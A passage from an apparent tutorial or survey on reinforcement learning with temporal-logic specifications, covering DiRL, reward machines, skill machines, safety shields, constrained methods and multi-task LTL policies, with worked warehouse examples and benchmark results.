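Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL in simulated buildings with 9 and 16 rooms, where a point robot chose its speed and direction at each step. They compared it with the SPECTRL compiler, the truncated LTL margin, and two methods for reward machines, QRM and a hierarchical one, each with and without counterfactual experiences. They also compared it with R-AVI, an earlier method that also plans over regions but trains every edge several times, each time from different start states.

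In the nine-room building, most methods learned to reach either of two corner rooms. The next task was to continue to a third corner, but walls separated one of the first two from it. Only DiRL and R-AVI learned this task. In the hardest version, an obstacle lay on the way to the corner that led to the third, but not on the way to the other, and only DiRL succeeded.

In each segment of a task in the 16-room building, the robot had to reach the diagonally opposite corner of a rectangle of rooms through one of the other two corners. Each segment adds four edges to the graph, and the longest task had four segments. No other method could learn a task of more than one segment, while DiRL quickly reached a high average success rate over ten runs on every task. DiRL also did so when some doors in the building were blocked.

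The number of steps DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. In the tutorial's plots for tasks of this type, the training curves extend to about 4 million steps for one segment and 17.5 million for four, about a million per edge in both cases.

The robot arm had to pick up a block and bring it to a goal. The specification divided this into four stages: hold the open gripper just above the block, grip the block, lift it, and move it to the goal. According to the tutorial, DiRL needed fewer than 400,000 samples in this environment. The other methods were ineffective. In a harder task, the arm could choose between two pairs of goals. DiRL took somewhat longer on this task but ended up about as successful.

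DiRL had an advantage in these comparisons because it could start training in the middle of a task, while most of its competitors always started at the beginning. Jothimurugan and colleagues gave the competitors longer episodes, but this only partly makes up for the difference. They suggest that the reward-machine methods failed for lack of high-level planning. Planning alone is probably not enough, though, because R-AVI had both planning and access to start states in every region and still failed on the longer tasks. Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute its failure to training edges repeatedly.

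DiRL's performance also depends partly on how detailed the user's specification is. In the pick-and-place task, the formula specifies that the arm must grip the block before lifting it. If the user had written only "eventually the block is at the goal", the graph would have had a single edge, and DiRL would have been no better than the algorithm it uses to train that edge. The same is true of any task that consists of reaching one difficult goal. However, AutoSpec, from *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025), tries to refine such coarse formulas automatically.

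### Better policies that the search can miss

DiRL doesn't guarantee an optimal policy, even if it trains every edge perfectly. Dijkstra's algorithm requires fixed edge weights, but the weight of an edge depends on where the robot enters the region. Suppose the robot must continue from C to a fourth region, D. One route brings it to the north side of C with probability 0.72, and from there it reaches D half the time. Another brings it to the south side with probability 0.65, and from there it reaches D 90% of the time. The search keeps only the route more likely to reach C, so the robot succeeds with probability 0.36 instead of 0.585.

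The final policy also follows the same path from every start state. Suppose the warehouse had a good door from E to C. From the west half of A, the route through X succeeds with probability 0.95 and the route through E with probability 0.3. From the east half, these probabilities are reversed. If the robot is equally likely to start in either half, each fixed path succeeds 62.5% of the time, but a policy that chose its path based on the starting position would succeed 95% of the time. Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a modified algorithm could overcome it. Since the graph has no cycles, DiRL also can't handle a patrol that goes on forever.

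### Options on the edges of a reward machine

The hierarchical method that Toro Icarte and colleagues developed for reward machines can choose a different route from each start state. It trains an option, which is a policy with a rule for when to stop, for each pair of machine states with a transition between them. In an office task where the robot must bring both coffee and mail, the useful options are:

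- get coffee first
- get mail first
- get mail when the robot already has coffee
- get coffee when it already has mail
- go to the office with both.

An option stops when the machine changes state. It receives the machine's usual reward, plus a bonus if the machine moves to the intended state. A second policy uses the robot's position and the machine state to pick the next option, and learns from the machine's rewards. It can therefore learn to get the coffee or the mail first, depending on which is closer. Each step in the environment updates all the options, so the simulator never has to return to the middle of a task. The machine can also contain loops.

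Each option is trained only to finish its own subtask as soon as possible, so the hierarchical agent went to the nearest coffee machine in the office and the running robot overshot its turning points. DiRL's edge policies are also short-sighted, since each maximises the chance of reaching the next region regardless of what comes afterwards.

The warehouse example shows another weakness. In the smallest machine for the formula, X and E lead to the same state, so a single option covers reaching either one. That option goes to whichever region is easier to reach, and the second policy cannot select X specifically. To fix this, the designer would have to give X and E separate machine states, which the abstract graph does automatically.

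The options also make training slow. With all ten water-world tasks, a run took 37.1 hours, about 60% longer than with CRM.

*Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) lets one reward machine call another, so a routine such as "make a plank" needs only one description however often it occurs. With a hand-written hierarchy, learning converged faster than with an equivalent flat machine. In some cases where learning the flat machine was infeasible, an agent could still learn the hierarchy from its runs.

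### One network per automaton state

A designer can also split up the policy without splitting up the objective. Lim, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2019), in *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, gave each automaton state its own actor network, which chooses the action, and its own critic network, which estimates the discounted reward still to come. Only the networks for the current automaton state learn from a given step. If q′ is the automaton state after the step, the critic for the current state moves towards

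r + γ Q_q′(s′, μ_q′(s′)),

where Q_q′ and μ_q′ are the critic and actor for q′. If the step completes a subtask, this estimate therefore comes from the next subtask's critic. A robot that enters X near the door to C gets a higher value than one that enters at the far end, so the modular method doesn't have the short-sightedness of options. The drawback is that the reward has to work its way back from the last subtask to the first.

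Lim and colleagues trained a simulated Mars rover on satellite images. In the first task, it had to visit one group of sites and then another, riskier group, while avoiding unsafe ground. After 10,000 episodes, the modular version succeeded from 98.8% of landing positions, compared with 21.4% for standard DDPG. In the second task, the rover had to visit a series of points around the rim of a crater without falling in. With 13 sets of networks and about five hours of training, it succeeded in all 200 test runs. Training needed a penalty for falling in, because without one the rover kept trying to cut across the crater.

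Lim and colleagues also tried a single set of networks with the automaton state as an extra input. They blame its poor performance on an artificial ranking of the automaton states. This explanation is plausible when the input is a number such as 1, 2 or 3, but they report the same problem with one-hot codes, which use a separate input for each state and don't rank them.

In *Topology-Guided Modular Actor-Critic Learning for Continuous Systems under Temporal Objectives*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2023) also use separate networks but update the values in a fixed order, starting with the automaton states closest to completion. They prove that this order preserves optimality. With both changes, a simulated car's success rate rose from 26.0% to 71.5%.

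Their order is the reverse of DiRL's. Working backwards, a learner learns the value of entering X at each point before it trains the route from A. But it hasn't yet learned where the robot will enter, so it may train on parts of X that the robot never visits. DiRL learns the entry points before it learns their values.

### Skill machines

Most of these policies are specific to one formula. An option for "go to a button" is of little use if the next task is "go to a button without crossing a blue region", because the option may drive through one. Three labels already give 2^(2³) = 256 logically different conditions that a robot might have to reach, and as many that it might have to maintain. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) therefore trains one skill per label and combines the skills by calculation.

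Each skill is a value function Q(s, g, a) that also depends on a goal g, the set of labels that hold when the robot decides to stop. Two skills A and B combine as follows:

- "A or B" has the value max(Q_A, Q_B).
- "A and B" has the value min(Q_A, Q_B).
- "not A" has the value Q_max + Q_min − Q_A, where Q_max and Q_min are the values when every goal earns the highest or the lowest reward.

The minimum works because the goals are separate. With ordinary value functions, a robot standing between a blue ball and a red box would get a high value for both "blue" and "box", and so for "blue and box", even if there were no blue box. With separate goals, stopping at the ball earns nothing for "box" and stopping at the box earns nothing for "blue", so both minima are low. The skills also record whether certain labels have changed along the way, so the robot can distinguish a button it reached by crossing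 a blue region from one it reached safely.

For a new formula, a program builds the reward machine and plans over it as if the robot could produce any label at will. In each machine state, the robot combines its skills to trigger the most valuable transition while avoiding those with a value of 0. This requires no further training. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the resulting policy completes the task if the environment is deterministic and the robot can bring about every transition's condition from every state. The policy may not be optimal, because each combined skill is optimal only for its own subtask.

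In the warehouse, the first skill would be "X or E" with O as a constraint. Its value is the larger of the values for X and E, so the robot would go to E if E is closer. If it can then get back from E to A and through X to C, it completes the task by a detour. Otherwise, the theorem doesn't apply and the robot is stuck. The plan uses only the reward machine, which doesn't represent the walls.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested skill machines in the office grid with 11 skills. These took 100,000 steps to train and were used for all tasks. In the hardest task, the robot had to deliver mail until none was left, then bring coffee while people were in the office, then patrol four rooms. Ordinary Q-learning and CRM failed to learn it in 400,000 steps, but the hierarchical method succeeded. The skill machine was close to optimal from the first episode, and training it further with Q-learning gave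 the best results.

In another environment, where the robot saw only images, skill machines were again close to optimal on average. But on the tasks with the hardest constraints, small errors in the skills sometimes added up to failure. This approach makes most sense when the robot will receive many tasks with the same labels, since a single task may not justify the initial training.

### Subtasks without an order, and subtasks as a curriculum

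*Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2024) presents an algorithm that needs only a list of labels from the user, marking possible subtasks such as "coffee", "mail" and "office". The environment gives a reward when the whole task is done. At every step, one policy chooses a subtask based on the current state and the subtasks completed so far, and a second policy chooses an action for that subtask. If the first policy chooses coffee and the robot picks up the mail instead, the algorithm corrects the training data to show the subtask the robot completed.

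In eight environments with rare rewards, the method outperformed earlier ones by a wider margin as the tasks became harder. Without a formula, however, the reward alone defines success. With three labels, there are also 3⁵ = 243 possible lists of completed subtasks after five completions, and an automaton would merge the lists that leave the same work to do.

*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) keeps the full specification and uses its parts as a curriculum for a single policy. The leaves of a temporal behavior tree are STL formulas, and its inner nodes combine them in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. A parallel node can require, say, at least three of five targets, which takes a much longer formula in LTL. The policy first learns individual leaves, then larger branches, and finally the whole tree. Training moves to the next part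 when the policy's margin on the current one is high enough, rather than after a fixed number of episodes.

If progress stalls, a program divides a run into the segments that best match the subtasks and calculates a margin for each. When a run has a margin of 0.4 for "reach X" and −3 for "reach C", training can concentrate on the second subtask, which needs more practice. Using a single policy avoids having to match one policy's end states to another's start states. But as Krsmanović and Finkbeiner point out, a reward based on the margin can still favour the wrong policy in a stochastic environment.

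### Verifying one subtask at a time

Splitting a task can also make it easier to prove that the learned policy works. Tools for verifying neural network controllers approximate the set of states that the system could reach, and over a long task the approximation errors become too large. Jothimurugan's 2023 dissertation addresses this for a simulated race car with a LiDAR (laser distance) sensor. The tracks consist of a few types of segments, such as straights and sharp turns. The car has a controller for each type and another network that recognises the current type from the LiDAR readings.

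The proof can then cover one segment at a time. If each controller takes the car safely from every state in a segment's entry region to the next segment's entry region, the car can complete any track made of these segments, however long. The dissertation reports that training controllers in this way makes verification faster.

DiRL estimates a success rate by averaging over the recorded start states, which doesn't prove that the rate holds from every state. With an estimated rate of 0.8 from X to C, the robot may still always fail from one corner of X. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* describes CLAPS, a 2023 method that also splits SPECTRL tasks into subtasks but learns neural network policies with formal guarantees. If the robot were guaranteed to reach X with probability at least 0.9 from every state in A, and C with probability at least 0.8 from every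 state in X, it would complete the warehouse task with probability at least 0.72 from anywhere in A.

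## Enforcing safety requirements outside the reward

In the warehouse task, the robot should reach C and never enter O. A single reward for both requirements has to set how many deliveries offset one collision. Another option is to reward only the delivery and enforce the safety requirement separately.

### The penalty trade-off

Suppose the robot earns 100 for delivering a box to C and pays 1 for every move. Hitting O ends the run and costs a penalty P. The short route from A takes 10 moves, but 5% of the time the robot hits O just before it arrives. The long route takes 30 moves and has a collision risk of 0.1%. The robot can also wait in A, which costs nothing. The expected rewards are:

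- Short route: 0.95 × 100 − 10 − 0.05P = 85 − 0.05P
- Long route: 0.999 × 100 − 30 − 0.001P = 69.9 − 0.001P
- Waiting: 0

The two routes have equal value when 15.1 = 0.049P, or P ≈ 308. With a smaller penalty, the robot takes the dangerous shortcut. With a penalty above 69,900, even the long route has a negative value, so the robot does best by never leaving A.

The range between these values is wide, but it depends on risks that the designer doesn't know. If the short route's risk is 0.5%, the robot switches to the long route only at P = 4,900. If the risks are 5% and 4%, no penalty makes the long route best. The robot takes the short route when P is below 1,700 and waits when P is above 1,700.

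A penalty that is right for a trained robot can be too large for one that is still learning. If P is 1,000, a robot that collides on 10% of its trips along the long route earns 90 − 30 − 100 = −40 per trip on average, so it may learn to stay in A before it learns to drive.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, found that larger penalties made training slower on a small grid with lava. They also derive a penalty that makes the safest policy optimal for any task rewards between R_min and R_max:

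(R_max − R_min) · D/Δ.

D is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, and Δ is the smallest difference between two policies' chances of ending safely. In the delivery example, this gives a penalty of 100 × 30/0.049, or about 61,000. This is far above 308 because the penalty has to work for every reward function in the same range. The theorem also assumes that a policy that never ends the episode is infinitely bad, which rules out waiting. Since D and Δ depend on the unknown transition function T, the algorithm estimates the penalty from the values it has learned so far.

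Deterministic environments are easier, because each action either leads to an unavoidable violation or doesn't. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that a fatal mistake leads to an unsafe state within H steps, and that the agent then receives −K at every step forever. Comparing the best outcome after a mistake with the worst outcome of staying safe shows that safe actions have higher values if

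K > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, any K above 0.11 is enough.

### Building a shield

A shield is a component that blocks actions that could violate a safety requirement. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the construction using a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and 0 to 1 litres flow out at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The agent's goal is to save energy, and it doesn't know how energy use depends on the water level. A program builds the shield as follows:

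1. It translates the safety formula into a safety automaton, which enters an error state as soon as a run violates the formula. Here the automaton also tracks how long ago the valve last moved.
2. It takes an abstract model from the designer, which lists the possible outcomes of each action without their probabilities. For the tank, the model needs only the water level and the ranges of the flows.
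3. It combines the automaton and the model into a product and treats this as a game. The agent chooses an action, and the environment chooses any outcome that the model allows. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. It computes the winning region, which contains the states from which the agent can avoid the error state forever. It first marks the error state, then marks each state where every action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The unmarked states are the winning region.
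5. In each state of the winning region, it blocks every action that could lead out of the region.

The finished shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could empty the tank before the agent is allowed to open it again.

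Every state in the winning region has at least one allowed action, so the agent never gets stuck. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation of the requirement whatever the agent did next.

The construction works for requirements whose violation can be detected after finitely many steps. A shield can't make the robot eventually reach C. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the 2025 review by Bettina Könighofer and colleagues, a shield can still block actions that would make reaching C impossible, such as draining the battery.

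### Shielding during training or only in use

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The designer can then penalise the original choice or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the agent may learn to choose unsafe actions, which do no harm as long as the shield corrects them. Under either option, Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training, because the learned policy may still contain unsafe actions.

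The usual convergence proofs still apply with a shield during training if the shield's rules are fixed and the agent can observe the shield's state. Under those conditions, the environment and the shield together form another MDP.

A designer can also add a post-shield to a finished policy. This may be reasonable if the robot trains in a simulator, where collisions do no harm. But the policy will not have learned what to do when the shield intervenes. A robot trained to take the short route could keep choosing the same blocked move and never arrive. On a physical robot, avoiding collisions during training is another reason to use the shield from the start.

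### Absolute and probabilistic shields

The tank's shield guards against every outcome in the model, however unlikely. If the warehouse robot had a one-in-a-million chance of slipping into O from every state, the winning region would be empty. A probabilistic shield allows some risk, but its model must include probabilities.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) computes each action's risk, which is the probability of a later violation if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield blocks an action if δ times its risk exceeds the risk of the safest action. If δ is 0.5 and the safest action has a 1% risk, the shield blocks every action with a risk above 2%. The 2025 review instead sets a fixed limit on the risk within the next h steps. Without such a horizon, a tiny risk that recurs forever would make an eventual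 violation certain.

If the shield's horizon h is too small, the shield misses dangers further ahead. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with two roads, each 100 steps long. On the risky road the agent earned 9.57 on average and reached an unsafe state 40.1% of the time. On the safe road it earned 5.12 and was never unsafe. An unshielded agent took the risky road despite a strong penalty, as did agents whose shields had horizons of 6 to 75 steps. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, the shield made the agent take the safe road.

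Judging each action separately also fails to limit the total risk of a run. In an example from the 2025 review, the agent chooses between A and B at each of four steps. A is safe, B leads to a violation with probability 0.1, and the probability of a violation over the whole run must not exceed 0.1. The shield allows B every time, because the agent could choose A at every later step. An agent that always chooses B violates the requirement with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

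*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield of this general kind can both enforce such a limit and allow every policy that respects it. Suppose the robot starts in one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and an action that always leads to a violation, and the limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the bad action only in the first room respects the limit, and so does one that takes it only in the second. A shield that allows both policies must allow the bad action in each room, because its decision in one room can't depend on what the robot would have done in the other. It therefore also allows a policy that takes the bad action in both rooms and always causes a violation.

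Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) get around this in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by making the agent declare its plans. The shield tracks a violation budget, the probability of failure the agent is still allowed. Before each step, the agent assigns a budget to each possible next state, and the expected budget after the step must not exceed the current one. In the two-room example, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to one room and 0 to the other. In the four-step example, choosing B once uses up the whole budget of 0.1, so the agent must choose A afterwards. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows stays within the limit. If the risk calculation is exact, the shield also doesn't reduce the best reward a safe policy can achieve.

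### Experiments with an accurate model

The 2025 review demonstrates both kinds of shield on a simulated delivery drone. In the first test, the drone had to avoid buildings and a second drone. In the shield's model, the second drone actively tries to cause a collision. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never violated the requirement and learned an efficient route much faster than the unshielded agent. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, after many collisions.

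In the second test, wind had a 5% chance of blowing the drone off course at each step. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and limited the risk to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. The unshielded agent learned the shortest path, through a narrow gap. The agent with a limit of 0 flew all the way around a building and earned less reward. The agents with limits of 0.03 and 0.05 passed between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from them, and they learned faster and earned more reward than the other two agents.

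Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a large penalty as an alternative to shielding. On a 9 × 9 grid with bombs and walls, the unshielded agent with the large penalty never reached the highest reward, although a shielded agent and an unshielded one with a smaller penalty did. In a driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, shielding prevented all violations but left the score about the same.

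Jansen and colleagues report that shielding reduced the number of training episodes by orders of magnitude in Pac-Man and in a warehouse with service robots. A likely reason is that a shielded agent spends less time in situations that end its run early.

### The missing model

A shield's guarantee holds only if its model is correct about everything that matters for safety. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent wins the game as soon as the environment does something the model rules out, so the guarantee no longer applies after that point. The guarantee also depends on the sensors. As the 2025 review points out, a shield can keep a drone out of states labelled "collision", but it can't ensure that a vision system recognises the obstacle.

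Hamel-De le Court and colleagues object that the necessary model is seldom available. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that this is the main drawback of shielding but consider it unavoidable, because nobody can rule out unsafe actions in advance without knowing something about their consequences.

The model behind a shield can be coarse. For the simulated car, the shield only had to track which sides had a wall less than 60 pixels away. Jansen and colleagues leave the rewards out of their safety model. With 40 places where the robot can collect a reward once, a full model needs 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, copies of each position to record which rewards remain. Their safety models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller. A coarse model still has to include every dangerous outcome, though, and if it includes too many impossible ones, the shield becomes needlessly strict.

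Another option is to learn the model from data. Jansen and colleagues record how other agents move in small training layouts and use the observed frequencies as probabilities in larger ones. Such estimates can be wrong, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use intervals that contain the true probabilities with high confidence, and assume the worst case within them. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the shield blocks the action unless more data lower the upper bound to 20% or less.

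They tested this in three environments, with 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state. Shields that used simple estimates often missed the required safety level when samples were few. Shields that used intervals met it but earned less reward at first, and with very little data the program could not construct them. Each measurement used only 15 test episodes, which is too few to detect rare failures. The method also needs the transition graph or a lower bound on the transition probabilities, as many PAC algorithms do. The samples have to come from a simulator or from earlier, unshielded runs.

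Brorholt and colleagues instead learn the probabilities during training, assuming the graph is known, and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. At first nearly every action looks unsafe, so the shield allows only those close to the safest one. An agent restricted this way might never learn that a blocked action is harmless. The agent therefore ignores the shield 5% of the time and takes a random action, so violations can occur during training.

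In a test where the agent had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well, the final policy crashed in 4.0% of episodes with this shield and in 99.2% without one. It earned 8.27 with this shield, compared with 19.86 under a shield given the true probabilities. In an aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe 8.3% of the time, above the shield's 5% limit. The agent had learned one imperfect route early on, and the shield then kept it on that route because a lack of data made the alternatives look riskier.

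For continuous systems, Tanmay Ambadkar's 2026 thesis summary describes two approximate shields. SPARKD learns a representation in which the robot's motion is roughly linear, then finds the safe action closest to the one the agent chose. RAMPS adds a safety margin based on the model's estimated error and plans several steps ahead, because a robot with delayed controls may otherwise brake too late. Ambadkar reports that RAMPS significantly reduces violations. The RAMPS guarantee depends on the error estimate, which, like the model, comes from data.

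### Restraining bolts

A restraining bolt, named after a device that controls droids in Star Wars, gives an agent with its own goal extra rewards for satisfying logical formulas. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), the bolt has its own sensors and a list of finite-trace logic formulas, each with a reward. It runs an automaton for each formula and sends the agent the automaton states and rewards. The agent adds these rewards to its own and learns as usual.

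In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party but can't tell the guests apart. The bolt can identify the guests and their ages, and its formula requires one drink and one snack for each guest and no alcohol for minors. With two guests, the robot learned to follow these rules after about a minute of training in simulation, although it never received the guests' identities or ages.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the agent can learn an optimal policy for the combined reward from its own features and the automaton states. The proof assumes that the features and states are enough to predict what happens next. That was true in the test, where the guests sat in fixed places. If an adult and a minor swapped seats between parties, the robot might not find out where the minor was until it had served the wrong drink.

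A bolt needs no model of the environment, and its formulas don't have to be safety requirements. But De Giacomo and colleagues don't guarantee that the agent will satisfy them, either during training or afterwards. The penalty trade-off also remains, because in the delivery example a bolt that gives a reward of b for every run without a collision has the same effect as a penalty of b. The robot takes the short route if b is below 308 and never leaves A if b is above 69,900.

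### The formula as a constraint

Constrained optimisation keeps the two objectives separate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state the problem as

maximise J(π) subject to J^φ(π) ≥ 1 − p,

where J(π) is the expected reward, φ is the safety formula and p is the largest acceptable probability of violating it. The user chooses p directly, which is easier than choosing a penalty. To give a standard algorithm this constraint, one can charge a cost of 1 when the safety automaton first enters its error state. The expected total cost is then the probability of a violation.

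Lagrangian methods solve such problems by adjusting a penalty during training. They raise it when the agent violates the formula too often and lower it when the agent is safer than necessary. If the limit in the delivery example is 1%, the robot switches to the long route once the penalty rises past 308, and the penalty then falls again. The best policy randomly takes the short route about 18% of the time. Its collision risk is exactly 1%, and it earns 72.7 on average before any penalty, compared with 69.9 for the long route alone. A learner with a deterministic policy may instead keep switching between the short route, with a 5% risk, and the long route, with a 0.1% risk.

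The constraint therefore applies to the policy the algorithm is looking for, and the policies it tries during training can violate it. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared their learned penalty with two constrained methods on simulated robots that had to avoid hazards, and report that the constrained methods often violated the requirement even with the allowed cost set to 0. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' violation-budget method solves the same constrained problem and enforces the limit from the first training step, but it needs a model accurate enough to build the shield.

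## Training one policy for many specifications

Most of the methods described so far train a policy for a single formula. If a warehouse robot has learned to visit X or E and then C, and the user now wants it to visit C first, training usually has to start again. Multi-task methods instead train a policy π(a | s, φ) that takes the formula φ as an input alongside the state s. The aim is zero-shot generalisation, which means that the agent carries out formulas it never saw in training, without further learning. Formally, the policy should maximise

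E( J^φ(π) ),

where the average is over formulas drawn from some distribution. Skill machines can also carry out new formulas without further training, but they combine separately trained skills by fixed rules. The methods in this section train one policy on many tasks.

When there is only one formula, the policy can determine what to do next from the number of the current automaton state. In the toy warehouse, u₂ always means "back from X, now visit E", but it means something else in another formula's automaton, so the policy cannot learn anything general from the number. A multi-task method therefore needs a description of the remaining work that means the same thing in every formula.

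### Rewriting the formula after each step

Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, give the policy the formula itself. After every step, a program rewrites it so that it describes only what remains to be done. This operation, known as formula progression, comes from work on planning by Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza in the 1990s. It has a rule for each part of LTL:

- A proposition becomes "true" if it holds at the current step and "false" if it doesn't.
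- For "not" and "and", the program rewrites the parts and keeps the connective.
- Next φ becomes φ.
- φ Until ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ Until ψ)), where φ′ and ψ′ are the rewritten forms of φ and ψ.

According to the last rule, either ψ comes true now, or φ holds now and the whole requirement carries over to the next step.

The warehouse task, with collisions forbidden until the robot arrives at C, is the formula

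φ = ¬O Until ((X ∨ E) ∧ ψ), where ψ = ¬O Until C.

Suppose the robot crosses a corridor, enters E, crosses another corridor and reaches C:

| Label | Rewritten formula | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| { } | (false ∧ ψ) ∨ (true ∧ φ) | φ |
| {E} | (true ∧ ψ) ∨ (true ∧ φ) | ψ |
| { } | false ∨ (true ∧ ψ) | ψ |
| {C} | true ∨ (true ∧ ψ) | true |

In the second row, ψ ∨ φ simplifies to ψ because every run that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ. If the robot enters O before it reaches C, the formula becomes "false".

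The agent receives a reward of 1 when the formula becomes "true" and −1 when it becomes "false", and the episode ends either way. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that a policy that sees only the current state and the remaining formula can achieve as much reward as the best policy that remembers the whole run. The remaining formula therefore replaces the automaton state, so no automaton has to be built in advance.

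The penalty brings back the trade-off between success and safety. Without discounting, a policy that never attempts the task has a higher expected return than any policy that violates the formula more often than it satisfies it.

LTL2Action encodes the formula with a graph neural network, which passes information along the edges of the formula's syntax tree. Each training episode uses a new random formula, and the largest set of tasks in the experiments had about 10³⁹ members. Pretraining the network on formulas alone, before using it in any environment, reduced the number of samples needed.

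Progression cannot provide a reward for tasks that never end, such as patrolling. Always Eventually X still requires infinitely many more visits after each visit to X, so the formula never becomes "true" or "false" and the agent would learn nothing.

### Automata as inputs

GCRL-LTL, which Wenjie Qiu, Wensen Mao and He Zhu published in 2023, trains a policy to reach one proposition at a time. For a new formula, it builds a Büchi automaton and searches the automaton for a sequence of subgoals, using learned values as edge weights. DiRL uses a similar search, but trains its policies for the edges of one formula's graph.

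Beyazit Yalcinkaya and colleagues developed RAD-embeddings in *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They first train an encoder that turns a finite automaton, or several automata that must all accept, into a vector. The policy then receives this vector as its task description. In a grid world, a policy trained only on sets of single-stage tasks completed 90% of tasks from a much wider range, including tasks with several stages. Because the automata read finite runs, the method can't handle recurring tasks. A follow-up, *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives a PAC guarantee for policies of this type. The theorem of Yang and colleagues rules out such a guarantee for the probability of satisfying a task without a deadline, unless the user knows something about the environment.

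Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, use limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which cover all of LTL. From the current automaton state, a program lists every path that leads to a cycle through an accepting state. It turns each path into a reach-avoid sequence

(A₁⁺, A₁⁻), (A₂⁺, A₂⁻), …

where Aᵢ⁺ contains the labels that move the automaton to the next state on the path, and Aᵢ⁻ the labels that move it off the path. In the warehouse task, the first step is to reach X or E while avoiding O, and the second is to reach C while avoiding O. For a patrol, the sequence repeats forever.

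The policy takes the sequence as input and trains on random sequences that become harder over time. If a new formula allows several sequences, the agent follows the one with the highest learned value from its current state. Since the policy can read the later steps, it can learn to prefer X to E when C comes next. Jackermeier and Abate discount every time step, so they accept a slightly lower satisfaction probability in exchange for faster completion. They also show that the bound for eventual discounting carries over to an average over many formulas.

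### One subgoal at a time

A policy that reads whole sequences may do badly on sequences longer than those it was trained on. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, therefore give the policy only the current subgoal, which is one label to reach and a set of labels to avoid. Their method, GenZ-LTL, trains on random subgoals and needs no complete formulas. At the start of the warehouse task, the two candidate subgoals are "reach X and avoid O" and "reach E and avoid O".

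GenZ-LTL also treats avoidance as a hard constraint instead of a fixed penalty. A function h is positive in unsafe states, and V_h(s) is the largest value of h on the run that starts in s. The objective is to maximise the reward for reaching the target subject to V_h ≤ 0 wherever some policy can achieve this, and to minimise V_h elsewhere. In practice, the algorithm uses a state-dependent penalty weight λ(s) that changes during training. As with other Lagrangian methods, the learned policy can still violate the constraint, whereas a shield with a correct model would prevent this. The agent picks the candidate subgoal with the highest V_r − λV_h, where V_r is the expected reward for reaching the target.

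The method also simplifies what the robot observes. Suppose the robot has a separate distance sensor for each colour of region. The program passes on the readings for the target colour and merges the readings for all the colours to be avoided, keeping the shortest distance in each direction. The policy then has only "target" and "danger" as inputs, so "reach green, avoid blue" and "reach blue, avoid green" become the same problem. This works only if the sensors for different labels are interchangeable, and the designer has to write the function that merges the readings.

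The agent switches to another candidate if the robot hasn't reached its target after somewhat more time than the slowest subgoal took at the end of training.

### The SpecRLBench comparison

Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, compare all five methods. Their benchmark has 19 environment variants, based on three kinds of task:

- a grid world with 12 letters, each of which appears twice in random places
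- a plane with coloured zones, where the robot is a point, a car or a four-legged "ant" and has either distance sensors or a camera
- a robot arm that must move through or avoid coloured regions in space.

Each method trained for 15 million steps with the same actor and critic architectures. The results are averages over five training runs, with 100 test runs each. Familiar formulas come from the same distribution as the training tasks. One of them is to visit c without touching a or b, then f without touching d or e. Unfamiliar formulas are longer and have automata that did not occur in training. For example, the agent must visit c or d without touching b, then f without touching e, then g, then i without touching h, and finally l. The success rates on familiar and unfamiliar formulas were:

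| Method | Grid world | Coloured zones | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.59 / 0.01 | 0.58 / 0.04 | 0.37 / 0.00 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.76 / 0.66 | 0.85 / 0.63 | 0.90 / 0.82 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.91 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 |
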